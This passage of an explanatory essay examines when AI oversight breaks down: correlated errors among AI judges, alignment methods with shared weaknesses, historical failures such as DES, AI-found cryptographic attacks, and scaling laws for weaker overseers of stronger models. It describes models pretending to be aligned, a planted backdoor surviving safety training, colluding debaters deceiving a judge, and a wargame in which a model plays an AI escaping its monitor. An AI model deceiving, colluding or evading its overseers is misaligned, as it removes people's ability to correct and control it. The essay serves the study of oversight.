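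Layers that look different can share weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with another kind of AI judge and found that both tended to make mistakes on the same cases. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that all safety measures rely on fallible people and devices. If one employee at the bank can reissue cards, raise limits and release payments, a fraudster who deceives that employee defeats all three layers. The objection is therefore strong when a system improves only at a narrow skill, such as imitation, but weaker when it also gets better at persuasion and at breaking into computers.

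### AI models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models, so it matters whether those models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of this called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

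CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On multiple-choice questions with *m* options, two models that give the correct answer average probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂ have a chance agreement of

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*m* − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers agreement on the same wrong answer. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options would agree on 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

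Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of questions, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, as measured by CAPA. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern among more than 350 models. In Goel and colleagues' tests, AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked a smaller model from its own family as correct 71% of the time and a more accurate model from another company as correct 67% of the time. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and their results do not show why the mistakes converge.

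Newer models have not reversed it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as *n* correlated ones is roughly

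*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which comes to 1.4 for these three. However many judges a developer adds, the number can't exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got 2.2 for nine models from seven families, with a ceiling of 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independence predicted fewer than one.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, perfect judges will all appear to fail on the same 3%. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels made little difference to the correlation, but they tested this on ten weaker judges, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

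Better judges can fail together less often even when their errors are more correlated. The accuracies and correlations reported by Hossain and colleagues imply that two of the weaker judges would both be wrong about 16% of the time, and two of the leading ones about 5%. However, the higher correlation means that adding another leading judge helps less. Mixing strong and weak judges raised the effective number of judges to 3.8, but a majority vote of the mixed group was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

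Studies of whether a model is safe can also all be wrong for the same reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of ten papers that each find no sign of scheming in a new model. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings.

### Alignment methods with shared failure conditions

*Alignment* methods try to make a model behave as people intend, mostly through training. Dung and Mai examined seven of them and asked which would fail under each of seven conditions:

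- the method costs more than developers will pay
- capability grows too far or too suddenly
- the model pretends to be aligned
- several models collude
- training on a narrow harmful task makes the model behave badly elsewhere
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

| Method | What it relies on | Fails if capability grows too far or too suddenly | Conditions that may defeat it |
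|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People's comparisons of answers | Yes | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI model's judgements, guided by written principles | Yes | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | Answers from a weaker supervisor | Yes | 6 |
| Debate | Two models arguing before a human judge | Yes | 5–6 |
| Representation engineering | Changes to a model's internal activity | No | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model that explains but does not act | Unclear | 1–3 |
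| Iterated amplification | People splitting hard tasks into easier ones | No | 2–4 |

(The ranges cover cases that Dung and Mai leave open or treat inconsistently.)

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest layers to add to current models, and they share five of the seven conditions, including growth in capability. But they might not all fail at the same time. Human feedback fails when people can no longer judge a model's answers, even if it reached that level gradually. Weak-to-strong training fails when a new model is too far ahead of the one supervising it, so smaller steps between models could keep it working longer.

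The analysis rests on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It does not estimate how likely any condition is, so nobody can use it to calculate a β. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a language model. Three standard training methods together failed to remove it.

Dung and Mai see most promise in combining methods with different weaknesses. Debate could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering does not depend on a person following the argument. They think both methods would still fail mainly if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. They knew of no highly capable general-purpose model trained with debate.

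## What predicts a breakdown, and how often it was foreseen

Dung and Mai had to reason about which conditions would defeat each alignment method, because most of the methods have not encountered those conditions yet. The older cases from engineering, security and machine learning have known outcomes, so we can compare the layers that failed with those that held.

Five features might predict a breakdown:

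- *Fixed capacity*: the layer's capacity stays the same or grows more slowly than the system.
- *Unstated assumption*: the layer depends on a fact that nobody wrote down or tested.
- *Slow response*: the system can do harm before the layer acts.
- *Cost or inability*: the layer works only while an attacker or AI model lacks the money, time or skill to get past it.
- *Adaptation*: an attacker or optimiser changes its behaviour in response to the layer.

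The table below applies them to 18 layers. Two of the layers, the ciphers DES and AES, are new here. They scramble data so that only someone with the key can read it.

| Layer | Fixed capacity | Unstated assumption | Slow response | Cost or inability | Adaptation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton's cooling jacket | Partly | – | Yes | – | – | Failed |
| Ariane 5 error shutdown | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Failed |
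| Therac-25 software checks | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | Failed |
| Patriot range gate | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Failed |
| Trackside signals at high speed | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Failed |
| Antivirus signatures | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Distorted-text CAPTCHAs | Partly | – | – | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| 55-day patching routine | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Trusted internal network | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Failed |
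| Average-speed reward | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| DES | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Therac-20 interlocks | Yes | – | – | – | – | Held |
| Ariane 5 self-destruct | Yes | – | – | – | – | Held |
| X-29 flight computers | Yes | – | – | – | – | Held |
| Cab signals | – | – | – | – | – | Held |
| Riverraid survival reward | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Held |
| Lean's proof checkers | – | Partly | – | – | Yes | Held |
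| AES | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Held |

Fixed capacity alone is a poor predictor of breakdown. All 11 failed layers had it at least in part, but so did five of the seven that held. The Therac-20's interlocks never changed, and they didn't need to, because they could keep the beam off however fast the operator typed.

Slow response separates the groups better, since it appears in five of the failures and in none of the layers that held. Reliance on cost or inability appears in six failures and one success, and unstated assumptions appear in six failures and two successes. Every failed layer combined fixed or lagging capacity with at least one of these three features.

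Adaptation predicts breakdown less well than one might expect. Six of the failed layers faced an opponent or optimiser that adapted to them, but all six also relied on that adversary lacking money or skill. Three other layers held under the same pressure, and of these only AES relied on such a lack. Skill alone doesn't get a false step past Lean's rules, and in Riverraid better flying raised both the proxy and the true score.

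AES and DES match on all five features, but brute force broke DES and has not broken AES. The smallest version of AES has a 128-bit key and DES has a 56-bit key, so trying every AES key takes 2⁷² times as much work. The five features can show that a layer has a threshold and what will carry the system past it, but predicting when that will happen requires measuring how far the system is from the threshold.

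These counts are not failure rates. Anyone who scores the cases already knows how they ended. Several entries are also debatable, such as the Patriot, which failed mainly because of how long it had been running.

### How people learned where the thresholds were

For some layers, a physical law gives the threshold. Before a train is built, an engineer can use the formula for braking distance to calculate the highest speed at which trackside signals can protect it. Japan's first high-speed line opened in 1964 with signals in the cab. But the formula helps only if someone applies it, and US regulators introduced their 80 mph rule in 1947, a year after a collision at Naperville, Illinois, killed more than 40 people.

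DES is the other failure that people had a usable number for in advance, which they got by extrapolating a trend. The inventors of CAPTCHAs also foresaw how their test would fail, since they built it on tasks that computers could not *yet* do, but they did not predict when.

In three more cases, the calculation was possible but nobody did it in time. Morton's engineers could have compared the cooled surface of the two kettles. Ariane's engineers could have run the new trajectory through the old software. The Patriot office had the Israeli data two weeks before the Dhahran attack and needed only to multiply the hourly drift by the expected running time.

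People discovered the limits of the other five layers through use: the Therac-25's software, antivirus signatures, the patching routine, the trusted network and the average-speed reward. People had a number and used it for two of the 11 failures, and better analysis of existing information might have raised that count to five.

### Twenty-three years of forecasts about DES

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible values. The obvious attack, called *brute force*, is to try them one after another, and its cost depends only on the price of computing. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls that he started estimating that cost as soon as the government published the proposed standard in March 1975. Other cryptographers kept revising the figure:

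| Estimate | Cost of the machine | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie, 1975 | $650 million | a week |
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 | $20 million | a day |
| Jueneman, 1981, for the year 1985 | $500,000 | an hour |
| Jueneman, 1981, for the year 1995 | $10 million | 2 seconds |
| Wiener, 1993 | under $1 million | 3 hours |
| Blaze and colleagues, 1996 | $300,000 | 3 hours |

The last row comes from *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), which called DES increasingly inadequate. US officials were still saying that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to decrypt a single message.

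In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, settled the matter by building the machine. It cost less than $250,000, tested about 9 × 10¹⁰ keys a second and found the key to a test message in 56 hours. It was lucky to find the key after searching only a quarter of the possibilities. A full search at that speed takes 9.3 days, and the average search takes half that. Six months later, the machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary computers together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

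The forecasters were right that brute force would defeat DES, but their cost estimates differed widely. Jueneman predicted that a $10 million machine in the mid-1990s would take two seconds per key, while Blaze and colleagues calculated six minutes, 180 times as long. Measured by machine cost multiplied by average search time, EFF's machine was about 30 times as expensive per key as the 1996 estimate for custom chips. Part of that gap comes from one-time research and design, which took most of the budget, according to Rambus's description of the project.

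Errors of this size matter less than they seem when capability grows exponentially. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 30 misses the date by a little over seven years. The forecasters also had an unusually easy problem, with one known attack, a cost they could express in keys per dollar, and a price trend that had been steady for decades.

Yet the warnings did not get DES replaced in time. At the end of 1997, between a third and half of the encryption products on the market included DES. The government adopted its successor, AES, in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005, thirty years after Diffie's first estimate. Diffie expected people to keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in the equipment.

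### Schedules for longer keys

After DES, cryptographers tried to work out in advance how long keys would need to be. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a key needs two more bits every three years to stay equally safe. In 1996, Blaze and colleagues judged that 75 bits were enough at the time, added 14 to cover the next 20 years, and recommended at least 90.

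Lenstra and Verheul (1999), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications*, made every assumption explicit. They supposed that DES had been adequate for business until 1982, that computing power per dollar would keep doubling every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. The first trend adds two-thirds of a bit per year and the second a tenth, so the minimum key length in year *y* is about

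56 + 0.77 (*y* − 1982)

This gives 70 bits for 2000, 86 for 2020 and 90 for 2026. Blaze and colleagues had recommended 90 bits for protection until 2016, ten years before this schedule reaches 90. The two schedules rise at almost the same rate and differ mostly in their starting standard for adequate protection.

Public attacks offer a check on the schedule. It retires DES after 1982, and EFF's machine came 16 years later. For RSA, a system that an attacker can break by factoring a large number, it retires 512-bit keys around 1986 and 768-bit keys around 1995. Researchers factored a 512-bit number in 1999 and a 768-bit one in 2009. The lag is between 13 and 16 years each time, so the trend held up well and the schedule had a fairly constant margin built in. (Intelligence agencies do not publish their results, so the real margin was probably smaller.)

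Encrypting with a 128-bit key also takes little more computing than with a 40-bit one, as Blaze and colleagues point out. By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, 128 bits would be enough until about 2075, so designers could stop following the schedule year by year and build in a large reserve. Few of the other layers in the table could add capacity so easily.

The formula assumes that nobody finds an attack on this type of cipher that works much better than trying every possible key. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" can make a system much weaker than people expect.

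### HAWK and the attack nobody scheduled

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from its stated sender. It was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. According to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), HAWK was one of nine candidates to reach the third round on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation in the second.

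Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in the field, found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Expert reviewers had studied HAWK for two years without finding it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers received the attack in June, Anthropic published it on 28 July, and the designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day.

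HAWK hides its key in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Recovering the key means finding a very short step between grid points, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that reduces the number of dimensions an attacker has to search. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that for a version of size *n*, an attacker only needs to solve the problem in *n*/2 + 1 dimensions. A user would have to double the key size to restore the original protection.

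The expected number of operations needed to attack the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Under Lenstra and Verheul's formula, attackers would take 34 years to gain that much. HAWK was weakened but not broken, since the larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed it.

The failure was partly foreseeable. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry efficiently could attack the scheme, but had left open whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the earlier work as, in hindsight, one modest step short of the attack. Unlike the Ariane engineers, the cryptographers had written down the assumption that mattered, but they couldn't tell whether it was true.

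Cryptographic schemes also broke suddenly before AI cryptanalysis. SIKE, another candidate for a quantum-resistant standard, was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. AI makes it easier to look for such attacks, so schemes that experts have studied little are now at more risk. In December 2026, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a statement by US security agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

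Cryptographers look for early signs of trouble by attacking weakened copies of a cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers test how many of those rounds they can break. Claude made the best attack of its kind on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. That attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it is still impractical, and it does not affect the full ten-round cipher. But the number of rounds broken can be misleading, because an attack can become far more practical without reaching more rounds. For LEA, a cipher with 24 rounds, the best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude's attack on 13 rounds needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

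### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

A forecast based on a trend also fails if capability jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described *emergent abilities*, skills that larger language models have but smaller ones lack, and that nobody could therefore predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to about 7 billion parameters could hardly add three-digit numbers, while the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. If dangerous skills appeared this way, a safety layer that was ample for one model could be inadequate for the next.

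Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring creates many of these jumps. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer hides partial progress. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Chance of getting each step right | Completes 10 steps | Completes 32 steps |
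|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Skill rises steadily in the first column, while success on the longest task stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when they scored it by the number of wrong digits. They also made image-recognition models appear to improve suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

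Later studies supported parts of both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until their general ability to predict text passed a certain point, even when scoring gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained weaker models briefly on a task and found that the jump appeared earlier. This let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability. So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all, and researchers can forecast some of the rest a short way ahead. The sudden falls that Pan and colleagues observed also fit the scoring explanation poorly, because commute times are not an all-or-nothing measure.

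The score that matters for a safety layer depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps may get nothing, so the harm can jump even if the intruder's skill grew smoothly. Measuring the steps as well as the outcome addresses this problem. On AISI's 32-step range, Claude Mythos Preview averaged only six steps more than the next best model, yet it was the first to complete an attack. Counting only complete attacks would have given no warning from the earlier model's results.

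### When the trend itself changes

Du and colleagues measured general ability by *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If some skills appear when loss falls to a particular level, how fast it falls determines when they appear.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, three METR researchers fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, all tested on the same unpublished code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

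Suppose that at the start of 2026 a developer knew a monitor would become inadequate once loss had fallen by another 0.11. The developer would have about eight and a half months to replace it under the new trend, rather than the five years implied by the old one. More data from before the break would have made the developer more confident in the mistaken five-year estimate.

It is less clear how much faster capability itself is growing. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. It adds that model capability indexes from METR and the research group Epoch AI show no break at that point, and that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less distinctly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,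 notes that the test data are limited and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

A more mundane explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up by applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow trend before 2026 was the anomaly, and the faster pace since then may not last. That would be somewhat reassuring about the future, but the developer's five-year forecast would still have been wrong.

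Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the progress came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Epoch AI finds that its index of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The index therefore sped up in 2024 while loss hardly moved. In 2026 loss began to fall faster but the index stayed on trend, so a forecaster who relied on either measure alone would have missed one of the changes. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in three measures but not in a fourth, which was based on coding tasks with only five attempts.

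The units used to measure capability can also mislead. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fast tenfold gain on short tasks is therefore weak evidence of how soon the next one will come.

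DES forecasters extrapolated the price of a single, well-defined operation. No comparable unit exists for what an AI model can do.

### The argument from past cases to AI oversight

People sometimes cite cases like these as evidence that oversight of AI models will fail as the models improve. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. As AI models become more capable, overseeing them becomes more demanding.
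2. The capacity of any given form of oversight stays fixed or grows more slowly.
3. So each form of oversight has a threshold, and continued progress will reach it.
4. When similar layers broke down in the past, people usually had no usable figure for the threshold beforehand.
5. For AI oversight, no law or dependable trend supplies such a figure.
6. So developers may pass a threshold without knowing it.

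The first premise is plausible for work that an overseer has to understand to judge, but it does not hold in general. The time needed to check a Lean proof, for example, grows with the proof's length but not with its cleverness. Training can also reduce the demand on the overseer. In Gray Swan's tests, some of the most capable models cheated least. A model that rarely cheats leaves its overseer with less to catch, provided the low rate is real.

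A good objection to the second premise is that people upgrade their safety layers. Antivirus companies moved from signatures to watching behaviour, railways moved signals into the cab, and AES replaced DES. AI developers can likewise use each new model to help oversee the next. The question then is whether the replacement will arrive before the old layer fails. HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody was using it, but DES took three decades to retire, even though the threshold was well known. An upgraded overseer may also help less than expected if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, as AI judges often do.

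The third step doesn't follow from the first two without more information. Demand can rise but level off below capacity, or the threshold can be too far away to matter in practice, as with a 128-bit key. Past breakdowns show that a large margin may not last long when growth is exponential, but they can't show how much margin AI oversight has. If the demand on a layer doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates for the length of security task that models can complete, a tenfold margin would last about 16 months and a thousandfold margin just under four years.

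The main weakness of the fourth premise is selection bias. Accident boards investigate rockets that explode, and nobody writes a report on a reused part that worked. Suppose engineers carry 1,000 safety layers over to stronger systems and 20 of them fail. If the histories describe all 20 failures but only 10 of the successes, a reader will conclude that two-thirds of such layers fail, when the true figure is 2%. The count of foreseen breakdowns, two in 11, is biased in the same way, because when someone foresees a threshold and avoids it, there is no accident to describe.

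The table's comparison of failures with successes helps only in part. Medical researchers often learn about causes by comparing sick people with healthy ones, but they have to pick the healthy group without regard to the suspected cause. The seven layers that held were instead chosen because they are informative. The cases still show how layers can fail. Ariane 5, for example, shows that an untested assumption can destroy a rocket, regardless of how many other rockets flew safely. Such cases are a reason to check each form of AI oversight for the same features, but they don't give the probability that a particular one will fail.

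On those features, AI oversight looks more like the failed layers than the ones that held. A person reading an agent's log responds slowly, a reward model's capacity is fixed until someone retrains it, and an argument that a model is too weak to escape depends by definition on the model staying weak. An important difference from the security cases is that a developer can stop training, inspect the model and run it again under the same conditions, whereas a defender can't study a burglar this way.

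The fifth premise may be the easiest to change. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to a reward model's usefulness, and it held for sixty times as many answers as the data used to fit it, though only for one narrow kind of layer under laboratory conditions. Researchers have since begun to measure how an overseer's success falls as the model it judges becomes more capable than the overseer. This could give developers a number to plan with, as cryptographers had for DES.

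## Overseeing an AI model stronger than its overseer

*Scalable oversight* is the study of how a person or a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The *capability gap* is the difference in general ability between the two. Some gap is tolerable, since a customer who can't bake can still tell that a loaf is burnt. Developers need to know how quickly an overseer's success falls as the gap widens.

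Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play games in which one model tries to deceive another, and measured how the results depended on both players' general ability.

### Measuring the gap with Elo ratings

Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which turn past results into a forecast of who will win. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the overseen model's rating is *D* points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

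*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the model wins half of their games. Its win rate falls to 36% when it is rated 100 points lower, 24% at 200 points lower, and 9% at 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap there means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. For each game, the researchers also calculated one rating for how well a model plays the overseer and another for how well it plays the overseen side. A large gap in general ability can produce a small gap in a particular game, or the reverse.

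They expected a model's game rating to depend on its general ability in three stages. A model too weak to follow the game plays badly, and a slightly better one plays just as badly. Above some level *g*₁, the game rating rises in a straight line:

rating = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁)

Here *E*₁ is the rating on the lower plateau, *g* is general ability, and the slope α is the number of game points a model gains per point of general ability. Above a higher level *g*₂, the rating stops rising because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

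All three stages appeared in a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the count to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Engels and colleagues asked language models to write programs that play the game, and the ratings levelled off once the models found this rule. The upper plateau matters for safety because, if the overseen model reaches it, making that model more capable does not make the overseer's job any harder.

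### Four oversight games

In Mafia, five models play villagers and try to work out which of the six players is secretly working against them. In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges which is right. In the code game, the overseen model hides a fault in a program and the overseer inspects the result. In the wargame, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome.

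| Game | Ratings as general ability rises | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer's rises, debaters' stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both rise, overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Both rise, overseen model's much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer's rises, overseen model's stays almost flat | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but this reflects hardly any skill because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. A 10% success rate in the other games reflects some skill, since a player acting at random almost never wins them.

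The steep line in the code game reflects programming ability more than skill at concealment. More capable models succeeded more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among the programs that worked, the overseer was no less likely to spot the fault when a stronger model had written the program.

The success rates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, since the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a maximum gap of 274 points. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines, assuming that they would not plateau and that the overseer would use the best possible number of intermediate steps.

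### Overseeing in several steps

In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. A developer could use this to oversee a model much stronger than the first trusted one, with each model judging only one slightly stronger than itself. The drawback is that every step has to succeed, whereas only one of several stacked safety layers has to work.

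Suppose both slopes are 1, the total gap in general ability is *G*, and the overseer has an advantage of *A* rating points when both players are equally capable. With *n* equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

*p*(*n*) = [1 / (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ

If the gap is 400 points and the overseer's advantage is 300, a single step leaves the overseer 400 − 300 = 100 points behind, and it succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer is 100 points ahead in each and succeeds 64% of the time, so both steps succeed 0.64², or 41%, of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 72% of the time, but all three succeed only 38% of the time.

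| Steps | No advantage | 300-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% | 94% |
| 3 | 3% | 38% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 93% |

Without an advantage, adding steps lowers the chance that oversight succeeds. The overseer then wins only half the time against an equally capable model, so even the smallest step succeeds at most half the time, and every added step must also succeed. At a 400-point gap, two steps are better than one under the formula only if the advantage exceeds about 174 points.

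The best number of steps is also small. Even an overseer with an 800-point advantage fails about 6% of the time, and adding steps doesn't help. Engels and colleagues compare such failure rates with other industries' standards, such as the US limit of one case of reactor core damage in 10,000 years of operation. To get close to that standard, a developer would need to give the overseer a much easier task.

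The formula treats the steps as independent. A shared cause of failure would improve the chain's odds, even though it weakens stacked layers. If the two steps, each with a 64% chance of success, always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 64% of the time instead of 41%. But a model that passes one step with a small undetected flaw may be a worse overseer at the next, which would lower the odds. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, so they could not tell which effect is larger.

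### Reading a threshold off the curves

The ratings seem to offer a threshold like the one engineers can calculate for a relief valve. But it depends on how often the overseer has to succeed. For a success rate *s*, the overseer needs a lead in the game of

400 log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*))

With slopes of 1, a 300-point advantage and a single step, this gives:

| Required success rate | Lead the overseer needs | Largest gap it can handle |
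|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 300 points |
| 75% | 191 | 109 points |
| 90% | 382 | none: it must be 82 points stronger |
| 99% | 798 | none: it must be 498 points stronger |

An overseer that wins half its games against a model 300 points stronger would still win less than 90% of them against a model of its own strength. If the estimated advantage were off by 100 points, every threshold in the table would shift by the same amount.

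If the overseen model's line is flat, as in debate, the formula gives no threshold, because making the debaters stronger doesn't change the result. It would be unwise to rely on this, because a line that is flat over 274 points may rise later, and the debate game assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

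The paper lists several other limits. A model that plays an escaping AI in a story is only role-playing, and might not be able to carry out its plan in reality. The models misbehaved because a prompt told them to, rather than because of anything they learned in training. The hidden faults in the code game were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. Chatbot Arena votes are a rough measure of general ability, since they partly reflect which style of answer people like.

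The curves are therefore more useful for comparing tasks than for setting a safe capability gap between the overseer and the model. By that comparison, the better tasks are those in which the overseer starts with a large advantage and gains more from added ability than the overseen model does. A developer could measure both properties on a new task before relying on it for oversight.

### Weaker judges of stronger models

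In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps a weaker judge. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and weaker models as judges on nine sets of questions. They compared debate with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for one answer, and with letting the judge answer alone.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Most judges also did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters had read an article that the judge could not see. When everyone had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better alone. Much of debate's value in these tests therefore came from passing on facts rather than helping the judge reason.

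When a consultant chose which answer to defend, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they were much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer, which is a more encouraging result for training.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a rule that predicts when debate helps. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a second copy acted as critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The gains below compare this with consultancy, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers:

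| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in judging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3–14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | none detected |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | none detected |

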